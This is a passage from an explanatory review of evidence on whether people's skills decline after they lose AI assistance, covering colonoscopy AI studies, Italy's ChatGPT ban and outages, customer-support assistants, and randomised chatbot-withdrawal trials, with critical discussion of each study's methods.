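Detection fell most at the two centres where it had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why detection fell further at Centre 3 than at Centre 2, but it explains the overall fall across the four centres less well. Without Centre 3, detection fell from 24.7% to 20.2%, a difference that could be chance. But leaving out the centre with the largest fall is bound to weaken the result, so this shows only how much the finding depends on that centre.

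### Other reasons detection may have fallen

The mix of patients changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. In the later period, 45% of the patients examined without AI were men, up from 38%, and the median age was 59, down from 62. Men have more adenomas and younger people have fewer, so the two changes would affect the adenoma rate in opposite ways. The adjustment accounted for both sex and age, but it divided age only into under 60 and 60 or over. The reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. Zhou thinks some differences between the groups probably remain.

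The doctors were also busier, as the number of colonoscopies in the analysis rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani suggests that less time or more fatigue could have lowered detection. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not check whether less time was a factor.

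Seasonal effects are hard to rule out because the earlier period fell mainly in autumn and the later one mainly in winter. A short study limits the influence of slow trends, but it doesn't account for other changes between the two periods. To do that, the study needed a comparison with similar centres that never had AI.

Detection with AI was lower than expected, which suggests that something besides lost skill affected the results. An earlier trial of the same software found that it raised detection by about 20% in relative terms, so detection with AI should have been around 34% if patients and doctors had stayed the same. It was 25.3% (186 of 734), lower than the doctors' unaided rate before the software arrived, although that difference was not significant. Detection would fall both with and without AI if patients had fewer adenomas, or if doctors were more rushed or had begun to search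 less carefully in general.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest, based on these figures, that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI, because doctors in the trials also use AI on other patients and may do worse than usual without it. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors who worked unaided in each trial had used AI before.

The doctors' behaviour may have changed without any loss of skill. They had the software on some days and not on others, so they may have kept waiting for its green box on days when it was off. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which doctors detected significantly less when they expected AI support. They also cite an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues, in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over colonoscopy images when AI was on. Osmani doubts that doctors with an average of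 more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill within three months, and thinks changed habits are another possibility. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors become less motivated, less focused and less responsible, which would be automation complacency carried over into unaided work.

In a letter about the study, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors who can rely on the software to spot polyps may put more effort into exposing the lining and judging which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this "skill reallocation" harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. The Polish figures show no benefit from such a shift, but Budzyń and colleagues did not measure how much of the lining the doctors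 exposed. In their reply to this letter and other criticism, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as a source of hypotheses and called for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real.

### Three years at a Japanese hospital

At a Japanese hospital, doctors worked both with and without AI for much longer, and their unaided detection did not fall. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers examinations from January 2021 to December 2023. The hospital had installed the software in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. The researchers matched patients with similar characteristics, which left 2,356 in each group.

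The researchers tracked performance with a cumulative sum, a running score that rises while a doctor does better than a target and falls while the doctor does worse. If the target is to find an adenoma in 25% of examinations, for example, each examination that finds one could add 0.75 and each that doesn't could subtract 0.25. A doctor who exactly met the target would end at zero. The method can reveal a gradual decline that a single three-year average would hide.

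Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI arrived kept improving in their unaided examinations, while those who had started below 25% showed no significant change. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) calls these results the first robust evidence that long use of AI does not cause deskilling. It also notes that the study came from one hospital and that the research team included developers of the software. It contrasts the results with a decline in Poland "especially among less experienced endoscopists", but all the Polish doctors were experienced.

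"Robust" is also too strong because the study had no control group of doctors who never used AI, so it cannot rule out that those who did would have improved more without it over the three years. It is better evidence against a large fall in unaided performance, at least at that hospital.

Henry and East object to the study on different grounds. Doctors found significantly more large adenomas and invasive cancers in the group without AI, and Henry and East think the software may draw doctors' attention away from dangerous polyps and towards trivial ones. Okumura's group answered in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that the numbers were small: 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it, and 79 high-grade adenomas without AI and 72 with it. The cancers also averaged 20.6 mm across, whereas the software mainly helps with small, subtle growths. Okumura's group therefore thought it more likely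 that the two groups of patients had differed in some unmeasured way.

The percentages in this exchange make the gap look wider than the counts do. The reply gives the rates of high-grade adenomas as 4.6% and 3.0%, but 79 and 72 cases in groups of 2,356 patients each are 3.4 and 3.1 per hundred patients. The published percentages would make sense as shares of all the growths doctors found, since AI adds many small ones to the total. The difference in cancers, 1.3 against 0.7 per hundred patients, is harder to attribute to chance, but it is unclear how a green box elsewhere on the screen would make a doctor overlook a two-centimetre tumour.

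If the rooms without AI received sicker patients, that would also have raised the unaided detection rate. The difference in patients could hide a decline over three years if it grew during that time, but not if it stayed constant.

### Trainees who learned with AI

Missed learning is a greater concern for doctors in training, who have yet to develop the skill. An editorial described in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* warns that trainees could rely too heavily on the software, and that it could hide their weaknesses until they have to work without it.

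Orzeszko and colleagues found the opposite. They followed six newly trained doctors in Poland, three trained with AI and three without. Training included at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. They then examined the first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies each doctor performed after training.

| Result in unaided work | Trained with AI | Trained without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with an adenoma found | 35.5% | 30.3% |
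| Patients with a sessile lesion found | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| Patients with an advanced adenoma found | 5.1% | 4.6% |
| Inspection time | 9 minutes | 8 minutes |

(Sessile lesions are flat growths that are easy to miss.)

Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that frequent alerts during training taught the first group to inspect the bowel more thoroughly. The longer inspection time fits that explanation, though the records lacked inspection times for 38% of patients. Green boxes may also give trainees feedback by immediately showing them what an overlooked polyp looks like.

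The difference in adenoma detection has a reported margin of error of about 2.4 points, but that calculation is based on the 6,000 patients, while the training affected only six doctors. Doctors' detection rates differ widely for many reasons, and Orzeszko and colleagues cite a range of 14% to 36% among trainees. If doctors' rates typically varied by 5 points around their average, two groups of three could easily differ by 5 points even with identical training. The study was also retrospective, so the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to train with AI. It shows that doctors can learn with AI and then perform well alone, but it is weak evidence that AI made them better.

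### Norwegian doctors before, during and after AI

A prospective trial in Norway came closer to testing a real withdrawal. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and aimed to perform at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Seven doctors were inexperienced, with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies, and six had performed more than 1,000.

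Pedersen and colleagues counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, instead of using the adenoma detection rate. The doctor judged the polyp's size by eye against an instrument. Counting this way needs no laboratory test and focuses on the polyps more likely to matter.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% (216 of 678) | 39.5% (257 of 651) | 36.3% (173 of 476) |
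| Experienced (6) | 28.3% (304 of 1,075) | 26.7% (291 of 1,088) | 27.2% (284 of 1,045) |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it (adjusted odds ratio 1.43, 1.11 to 1.84). After it was removed, their rate was practically the same as at the start in an analysis that accounted for who performed each examination (odds ratio 1.03, 0.79 to 1.34). The unadjusted rate was higher than at the start, largely because the mix of doctors had changed. Three doctors whose rates were below average at the start performed only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each after removal.

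This trial also had no control group that never used AI, so its doctors, too, may have missed learning they would have done without it. On average, their examinations in the last phase took place 17 months after those in the first, which left time to improve. But Pedersen and colleagues cite a study by Schult and colleagues in which trainees' detection stayed level after their first 300 colonoscopies, so there may have been little improvement to miss.

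For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio after removal was 0.93, with an interval of 0.76 to 1.12. Pedersen and colleagues concluded that they had observed no deskilling, but the interval also shows how large a loss they could have overlooked. The odds before AI were 304 ÷ 771 = 0.394, so at the lower limit

0.394 × 0.76 = 0.300, and 0.300 ÷ 1.300 = 23%.

The same calculation gives about 31% at the upper limit. The results are compatible with anything from a loss of 5 percentage points to a gain of 2, and the Polish fall was 6 points. The Polish odds ratio of 0.69 lies just outside the Norwegian interval, but the Polish interval extends up to 0.89, so the two intervals overlap. A rough test of the difference between the two odds ratios gives p = 0.07. The Norwegian result makes a large, lasting loss less likely but does not contradict the Polish result.

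The odds ratio of 0.93 is also not adjusted for changes in the patients. Among the experienced doctors' patients, the share who came for a check-up after earlier polyps or cancer fell from 11.4% to 8.0%. Doctors find polyps in about half of such patients, far more than in others. This change alone would lower detection by roughly half a percentage point, about half of the small drop from 28.3% to 27.2%. The best estimate of any loss of skill is therefore even closer to zero, though it remains uncertain.

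### Why the Polish and Norwegian results may differ

Pedersen and colleagues note that doctors in Poland worked unaided on some days while still using AI on others, whereas in Norway the AI had been withdrawn. They suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary and fade after removal. This would make sense if the doctors had been waiting for the AI to prompt them, since people who know that the aid has gone have less reason to wait. A decayed skill should not return so easily. But Pedersen and colleagues report one average for the whole period after removal, so they could have missed a brief dip at the start.

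The choice of measure may matter as much as the timing. The Polish rate includes adenomas smaller than 5 mm, which the Norwegian measure excludes. A doctor who had stopped noticing these tiny polyps would score lower on the Polish measure but not on the Norwegian one. Missing them would probably have less serious consequences for patients, and would be consistent with the unchanged number of advanced adenomas found in Poland.

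The experienced Norwegian doctors may also never have relied on the software, since their detection did not improve while they had it. If so, withdrawing it would have had little effect on them. Barkun and colleagues interviewed 13 Canadian doctors who had used such systems. Early-career doctors tended to respond to every alert, while mid-career doctors inspected the bowel themselves and consulted the alerts selectively. Most late-career doctors found the alerts distracting and stopped using the software.

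If that explains the Norwegian result, the Polish one is harder to explain. Most of the Polish doctors were far into their careers, so by this account they should have been among the least likely to depend on AI. Their software came on automatically, which may have made it harder to avoid, but changes in patients or workload are at least as plausible an explanation. A trial with staggered start and stop dates, of the kind Wang and Baiocchi propose, could separate these explanations if some doctors never used AI during the same months.

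### Evidence from other specialties

Research outside colonoscopy has focused on how doctors perform with AI. Sánchez bases the main findings of his review on nine studies from several fields, and only the Polish one measured doctors' unaided skill after a period of using AI.

The largest of the nine, a Swedish mammography trial with 105,934 women, compared AI-supported reading with standard reading by two radiologists. AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and reduced the reading workload by 44%. The trial's three main analyses cover cancers, false alarms and workload. They do not test how well the radiologists read mammograms after going back to reading without AI.

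That reduction in workload could affect skills in a way that colonoscopy software does not. A doctor using that software still inspects every patient's bowel, but a radiologist whose AI takes over part of the reading may see fewer mammograms. The experience of long-haul pilots suggests that practising less often can weaken a skill even after thousands of hours of flying. Whether this happens to radiologists depends on how they use the time they save, which they may spend reading other images.

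## Italy's ChatGPT ban and AI service outages

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and its maker, OpenAI, blocked access from the country until 28 April. Italian users had almost no warning. Researchers have used the ban, and unplanned outages of AI services, as natural experiments.

### Estimating the effect of a sudden loss

To estimate the effect of the ban, researchers compare Italy with countries that kept ChatGPT:

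effect of the ban = change in Italy − change in the comparison countries.

Suppose Italian programmers go from 100 contributions a week to 90 after the ban, while French ones go from 100 to 96. The estimated effect of the ban is −10 − (−4) = −6 contributions a week. The French decline stands in for the decline Italy would have had without the ban, for example because of a slow week before Easter. The estimate is wrong if something else changed in Italy alone at the same time.

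Workarounds and substitutes make the effect of losing ChatGPT look smaller than it was. Someone who reaches ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides the user's location, still has its help but counts as a person who lost it. Someone who switches to another AI tool also counts as having lost ChatGPT, but still has AI help. An outage of a few hours leaves less time to find a replacement. But a service may crash because unusually many people are using it, and those hours may be unusual in other ways too.

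People who lose an aid may produce less, work more slowly or make worse decisions, and one can happen without the others. An investor who skips a trade because ChatGPT is down has done less, but made a better decision if the trade would have lost money. Most of the studies measure output, because websites and stock exchanges record it automatically.

### Two studies of Italian software developers

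GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, keeps a dated public record of their contributions to open projects. Kreitmeir and Raschky (*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, 2024) and Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (*Beyond Code*, 2025) used this record to study the ban and reached conflicting results.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
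| Users | 36,358 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period | 4 working days before the ban and 4 during it | 8 weeks before, 4 during, 4 after |
| Main measure of output | Any output on a given day | Contributions per week |
| All Italian users | No significant change | −6.4% |
| Less experienced users | +8% | −15.2% |
| More experienced users | No significant change | No significant change |

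In the shorter study, less experienced users became about 1.9 percentage points more likely to produce something on a given day, compared with an average of 23%. The effect peaked on the second working day and then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving these users faulty code and that they were slow to spot the errors. They cite research by Kabir and colleagues in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong, and people overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They also consider the simpler possibility that ChatGPT was a distraction.

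Experienced users closed fewer "issues", which are reports of bugs and other outstanding tasks. Their chance of closing one on a given day fell by 0.8 percentage points from an average of 2%, though this drop is significant only at the lenient 10% level.

Kreitmeir and Raschky also report that the quality of less experienced users' work improved, based on project owners accepting a larger share of their proposed changes. But the measure appears to count every day without a proposal as zero. Its average, 2.6%, is almost the same as the share of days on which a user had any change accepted, and both rose by 1.2 points. The result therefore mostly reflects these users having changes accepted on more days, which is again a measure of output rather than quality.

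Bonabi and colleagues counted new projects, code updates and proposed changes. Italian users averaged just under six of these a week, so a fall of 6.4% is about 0.4 contributions a week. The loss was concentrated among novices, the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently. The researchers say novices had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended, though by then their output no longer differed significantly from its earlier level.

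### Why the two studies disagree

Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too few to show how a ban affects software projects, which go through cycles of design, coding and testing. This cannot be the main reason the two studies disagree, because in Bonabi and colleagues' own data output was 7.9% lower in the first week of the ban. That week, 1 to 7 April, includes all four days that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied.

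The measure of output does not explain the difference between the two studies' results either, because Kreitmeir and Raschky also found an increase among less experienced users when they counted contributions. Their results also held when they left out each comparison country in turn, so no single country explains the difference. The two studies' groups of less experienced users did differ. Kreitmeir and Raschky included anyone who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, about half of their sample, and some had been on the site for six years. The newest users may have needed ChatGPT while slightly more experienced ones did better without it, but Bonabi and colleagues found no significant change in their middle group.

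Kreitmeir and Raschky's results also depend on allowing Italy to have its own trend over the eight days, as they normally do. Without that adjustment, output rose significantly among Italian users as a whole. The 2024 paper replaces an earlier version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), which covered about 8,000 professional users and reported that Italian output had roughly halved in the first two working days before recovering.

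The longer study, by Bonabi and colleagues, is more convincing about the ban as a whole because they could check that output in Italy and the comparison countries had moved together for the eight weeks beforehand. Kreitmeir and Raschky's four days may have fallen in an unusual week. When they ran their analysis on the week before the ban, when nothing should have changed, their measure of accepted work fell significantly in Italy.

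### Workarounds and other tools

Many Italians got around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a jump in searches for VPNs and in the use of Tor, a network that conceals where a user is. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, they had attributed the quick recovery in output to such workarounds. To avoid this problem, Bonabi and colleagues repeated their analysis on the first week alone, when they thought few people would have a VPN. The early jump makes that assumption doubtful, but workarounds should only have made their estimate too small.

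Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Italians could still use Claude and Google's Bard during the ban, but according to Bonabi and colleagues, Bard reached Europe only in July 2023 and Claude in May 2024. Both teams agree that GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code, remained available. Bonabi and colleagues found that output fell by 5.2% in projects written in languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% in other projects. They consider these results similar and see no sign that many people switched to Copilot. The smaller fall is consistent with some switching, though the difference could also be due to chance.

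Nobody knows which of the developers had been using ChatGPT. If one in four had, and the ban affected only them, an average fall of 6.4% would mean that those users produced about a quarter less.

### What the developers lost

ChatGPT had been public for only four months when the ban began, so probably few developers had forgotten how to program. Output more likely fell because they lost ChatGPT's help and had to change their routine. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that novices had relied on ChatGPT too much or lacked the expertise to keep up their pace without it, but they did not measure novices' skill.

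The researchers tried to measure learning by counting how often developers used a programming language that was new to them. Such use fell by 8.4% during the ban, a drop significant only at the 10% level. But people can use ChatGPT to write code in an unfamiliar language without learning much of it, so the drop may mean that developers had less help rather than that they learned less.

Bonabi and colleagues also measured what they call knowledge sharing, which includes reviewing other people's code and joining discussions. It did not change significantly during the ban, but rose to 9.6% above its pre-ban level once ChatGPT returned. They suggest that developers used the time ChatGPT saved them to help others. But developers had ChatGPT before the ban too, so its return alone does not explain why they shared more afterwards than before. In the week-by-week results, the increase was significant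 in only one of the four weeks.

### Financial analysts' forecasts

Forecasts can be right or wrong, so they are a better test of judgement than the amount of code produced. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared Italian financial analysts with foreign analysts who covered the same companies. During the ban, detection software found less AI-written text in the Italians' reports. The Italians also issued fewer and less accurate earnings forecasts. The negative effects were stronger among analysts whose earlier reports had looked more like AI-assisted work, which makes an unrelated event in Italy a less likely cause.

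This is evidence that analysts made worse decisions without the aid, but losing its help could explain that even if their own judgement was undamaged. The change in the number of forecasts also complicates the result, because the forecasts analysts still issued may have been harder or easier than the ones they dropped.

Access to AI does not always make forecasts more accurate. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) studied the effect of generative AI that the financial data service FactSet added in 2023. Reports associated with FactSet drew on 26% more sources and covered 24% more topics, but their relative accuracy declined when analysts had more information to process. A machine-learning model that used the same information showed no such decline, so the cause seems to be how people handled the information. Analysts in that position might even forecast more accurately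 if they lost the AI.

### Share trading during ChatGPT outages

*Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) used outages to test whether investors rely on ChatGPT. Cheng and colleagues identified eight major outages during US trading hours between February and August 2023. These lasted from 18 minutes to four hours, and about two hours on average, according to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, an article for Singapore Management University. The outages fell on different days and at different times, so ordinary daily trading patterns were unlikely to explain the results. The researchers also searched the news to check that no other service had failed at the same time.

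Trading volume fell during ChatGPT outages, by roughly 10% of average volume according to Chong and roughly 6% according to Lee in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, another article from the same university. Neither explains the discrepancy. The drop came about 30 minutes into an outage, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders. The effect was stronger for companies that had just released news, which is consistent with this explanation.

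Cheng and colleagues measured activity and prices, but could not see whether any particular investor decided well or badly. They found that *price impact*, the amount by which trades move a share's price, fell during outages, which they interpreted as a sign that fewer well-informed people were trading. They also concluded that trading with AI makes share prices reflect companies' real value better in the long run. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* offers supporting evidence that prices adjusted to information more slowly during outages.

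*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) studies retail investors, who trade with their own money, and takes a less favourable view of ChatGPT. It uses 21 full outages in 2023 and 2024 from OpenAI's incident reports and compares each five-minute interval with the same time of day on the five previous trading days. Retail volume fell by 5.6% and the number of retail trades by 6.3%.

Prices also moved together less. A single market-wide pattern could explain 11.4% of short-term price movements during outages, compared with 17.0% at other times. He argues that ChatGPT gives many investors similar ideas, so they make the same mistakes at the same time, and that without it their mistakes partly cancel out. Overall volatility was 9% lower during outages.

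He also found a lower price impact, but treats it as a benefit because investors could trade without moving the price as much. To tell good information from shared mistakes, He checked what happened to prices after heavy retail selling. The price should stay down if sellers know something and recover if they are overreacting. With ChatGPT available, prices fell further over the next few minutes and recovered within days. That pattern weakened during outages, but mostly at the 10% significance level, and He found no similar overreaction among buyers. The evidence that retail investors decided better without ChatGPT is therefore only suggestive.

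These findings need not conflict with those of Cheng and colleagues, who saw larger effects among institutions than among retail investors. Trained fund staff may get useful information from the same chatbot that leads amateurs to sell in a panic. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (2025) reports that hedge funds using generative AI earned annual returns 3–5% higher than others, after adjusting for risk and other factors. It uses outages to support the claim that AI caused the difference. Other types of fund saw no significant gain.

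ChatGPT's influence on retail investors also seems to have mostly lapsed when the service was down. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes research in which these investors' trades began to match ChatGPT's assessments of companies soon after its release. The match faded during outages. News about companies keeps changing, so what an investor learned from yesterday's answers may be of little use today.

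An outage of one chatbot probably matters less now than in 2023. Cheng told Lee that large institutions use several competing tools. *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (LeCompte, 2026) describes work by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic that uses data up to November 2025 and separates failures of a single provider from simultaneous failures of several. If markets react much more to simultaneous failures, investors are probably switching between chatbots when only one goes down.

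### Customer-support workers without their assistant

The best field evidence that people can keep what an aid has taught them comes from customer-support chats at a software company. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 workers, most of them in the Philippines, as the company gradually introduced an AI assistant that followed each chat and suggested replies. Workers could use, edit or ignore the suggestions. With the assistant, they resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth resolved no more than before.

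Technical faults sometimes stopped the assistant's suggestions for a few minutes to a few hours. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer crashed the system while testing how much traffic it could handle. The assistant normally made no suggestion in 30–40% of chats, but that morning the share rose to almost 100%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues identified outages from the AI company's reports of its largest failures, then compared the length of chats during outages with those before workers had the assistant.

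During outages, chats were 15–25% shorter than before workers had the assistant. If they had merely been copying its replies, their chats should have returned to the old length or become longer. When an outage came one month after a worker started using the assistant, chats were barely faster than before, but after three months they were clearly faster.

The gains appeared only among workers who had followed the suggestions closely in their first month. Those who had often ignored them were no faster during outages, even after long access to the assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think workers learned by trying a suggestion and seeing how the customer reacted. The assistant might suggest a more sympathetic tone or a summary of the problem so far, and the worker could use the same technique in the next chat.

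The size of the improvement is hard to believe, because chats were only 10–15% shorter than before while the assistant was working, so workers appear to have been faster without its help than with it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that outages were rare and not necessarily random, so the chats during them may have been of a different kind. That is a more likely reason than the time saved by not reading suggestions. The estimates are also noisy. Easier chats alone would not explain why the improvement grew over the months, though a few unusual outages could have produced that pattern by chance.

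The difference between close followers and others is not conclusive either, because workers chose how much advice to follow. Workers who are keen to try suggestions may also learn faster from colleagues and practice. Even without AI, workers at this company improved with experience, from about 1.8 resolved problems an hour to 2.5 after eight to ten months. The main analysis adjusts for time in the job but cannot fully adjust for eagerness to learn.

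Speed is also the only outcome Brynjolfsson and colleagues could measure during outages, because their data did not show whether an individual chat had solved the customer's problem. A worker can shorten a chat by giving up early or giving a poor answer. The assistant did not reduce the share of problems solved in normal operation, which is reassuring, but that result does not cover outages. The outage evidence therefore shows that workers were faster, but only suggests that their unaided judgement had improved.

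Even with these limits, the result is a useful contrast to the case of the Finnish accountants, whose program did the calculations out of sight. The support workers saw each suggested reply, decided whether to send it and immediately learned how the customer responded. They had also received little other teaching. Before the assistant arrived, they had short weekly training sessions in which managers often just told them to work faster. An AI assistant may add less where workers already have good teachers.

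The most skilled workers may have had more to lose from using the assistant. They came to follow its suggestions as often as everyone else, even though the quality of their chats declined slightly while they used it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that they sometimes accepted an adequate reply instead of writing a better one. The outage analysis does not show separately how these workers performed without the assistant, so it remains possible that it taught beginners but weakened experts' habits.

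## Randomised trials that take chatbots away

In randomised trials, researchers decide who has a chatbot and when to take it away. This removes much of the uncertainty in the customer-support case, where workers chose how closely to follow their assistant and its failures were unplanned. Since 2023 several teams have run such trials with school students, consultants, programmers and members of the public.

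### Better practice and worse exams

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school practised maths with or without a chatbot in the autumn of 2023. About fifty classes each had four 90-minute sessions, which covered roughly 15% of the term's curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic the class had already studied. The students then worked through practice problems and sat a closed-book exam, in which every problem closely resembled one they had practised. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

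The groups differed only in how they practised. Some classes had their notes and textbooks, while the others also had laptops with one of two chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-4. "GPT Base" worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. For "GPT Tutor", teachers supplied the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes, and the researchers instructed the model to give hints without revealing the full answer. Every student in a class received the same treatment, but the school had already placed students in those classes at random. The main analysis leaves out honours classes, which the school fills differently.

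The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* gives the scores, with those for the chatbot groups adjusted for students' earlier grades, their teachers and other differences.

| Group | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbooks only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control group, and those with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the controls, and the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the controls. Because all the exam scores were low, the 17% amounts to 5.4 points out of 100, and the true loss could plausibly be from 1 to 10 points.

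When the researchers asked GPT Base for the answers to the practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time, but students do not seem to have learned its mistakes. Where it tended to make logical errors, students did worse on the practice problem but no worse than expected on the matching exam problem. If they had learned a faulty method, they should have repeated it in the exam. Its arithmetic errors also lowered students' practice scores about as much as its logical errors did, although arithmetic errors should be easier to spot. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students were mostly copying, which fits the chat records, where the most common messages to GPT Base were simply requests for the answer.

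The students with GPT Base did worse in the exam than the controls, but they did not think they had done worse or learned less. Those with GPT Tutor believed they had done better than the controls.

Nobody tested the students between the teacher's review and the practice, so the trial cannot show whether anyone lost knowledge. The more natural explanation is that students who copied learned less from the practice than those who solved the problems themselves. Missed learning was also the more natural explanation in the investment experiment by Bauer and colleagues.

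### Professionals doing unfamiliar technical work

A chatbot can also greatly improve people's performance while they have it, yet leave them no better or worse than a control group once it is gone. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues tested this in spring 2024 with management consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, most of whom had no coding experience (*Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*). One group had ChatGPT and brief training in using it for technical problems. The control group learned to use ordinary web resources, such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions.

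Each consultant received two of three 90-minute tasks: writing Python code to clean data, interpreting statistics, and building a model to predict football results. The researchers designed the tasks so that ChatGPT would get them wrong on its own. They scored the work against that of professional data scientists. Consultants with ChatGPT beat the controls by 49 percentage points on coding, 20 on statistics and 17 on prediction. Everyone then answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, and the two groups did equally well.

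An earlier version of the paper, *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, concluded that people retained "little to no knowledge". The newer version says only that there is no evidence that ChatGPT users knew more than controls afterwards. This caution is justified because the consultants had not answered the five questions beforehand, so both groups may have learned something from hours of work on the tasks, or neither may have. Five questions also give only a rough measure of knowledge, and one of them asked for the probability of three heads in three coin tosses, which many consultants probably knew already.

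Only 487 of the 986 consultants assigned to a group finished both tasks, 260 with ChatGPT and 227 without. If ChatGPT helped some weaker consultants to finish, the ChatGPT group in the final comparison would have been slightly weaker to begin with. The difference in numbers could be due to chance (p = 0.13), but the same problem is more serious in the experiments by Liu and colleagues.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) did find a difference in what people knew afterwards. In their experiment, described earlier, software engineers who had worked with AI scored 50% on a quiz, and those who had worked without it scored 67%. The 52 engineers had used a programming library (a package of ready-made code) that was new to them, so they had no knowledge of it to lose. The quiz covered the task they had just done, which probably made it a more sensitive test than the consultants' five questions. With so few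 people, the size of the gap is uncertain.

### Giving up when the chatbot disappears

Liu and colleagues ran three experiments with 1,222 American adults, recruited online for sessions of about 13 to 15 minutes. They counted skipped problems as well as measuring scores, because scores alone cannot show whether people stop trying.

In the first two experiments, people solved fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. The AI group had a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given it each problem and its solution, so a user could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After 12 problems in the first experiment, or 11 in the second, the researchers removed the chatbot and everyone worked on three more problems alone. Participants knew from the instructions that ChatGPT would be unavailable for some problems, but they didn't know when it would be removed.

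The third experiment used reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American college entrance test. People read two short texts and chose how one text's author would respond to the other text. The AI group answered five questions with the chatbot, then three without it. The controls had a sidebar of general reading tips, which also disappeared after the fifth question.

These are the results for the three final problems. The share of wrong answers is what remains after solved and skipped problems.

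| Experiment | Group | Solved | Skipped | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | AI | 57% | 20% | 23% |
| | Control | 74% | 11% | 15% |
| 2: fractions | AI | 71% | 10% | 19% |
| | Control | 77% | 7% | 16% |
| 3: reading | AI | 76% | 8% | 16% |
| | Control | 89% | 1% | 10% |

Skipped problems count as unsolved and account for about half of the gap in solved problems in each experiment. Wrong answers account for the other half, so giving up cannot explain the whole effect, although people who have lost interest may also answer carelessly.

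### Unequal exclusions and their repair

The first experiment has the largest gap but the weakest design. Liu and colleagues screened participants for basic skill, but people with the chatbot could pass by copying its answers. As a result, the screening excluded only 6 of the 191 people with the chatbot, compared with 43 of the 163 controls.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If the AI group had contained the same proportion of people who would fail the screening on their own, about 50 of the 191 should have gone. Only 6 did, so about 44 of them would still be among the 185 who remained. Suppose those 44 solved 10% of the final problems. For the group's average to be 57%, the other 141 must have solved about 72%:

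(0.57 × 185 − 0.10 × 44) ÷ 141 ≈ 0.72.

The controls solved 74%. On these assumptions, nearly the whole 17-point gap would come from the exclusions.

The second experiment fixed this flaw with an unaided pretest of three easy fraction problems, and its exclusions were nearly equal. The remaining gap of 6 percentage points in problems solved was statistically significant (p = 0.019). When Liu and colleagues kept only the people who had solved all three easy problems, about 140 in each group, the gap was 7 points (78% against 85%).

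The evidence on persistence held up less well after the correction. The AI group skipped 10% of the final problems and the controls 7%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.24). In the stricter comparison, the figures were 7% and 5% (p = 0.47). Liu and colleagues suggest that the average hides an effect among people who used the chatbot in a particular way.

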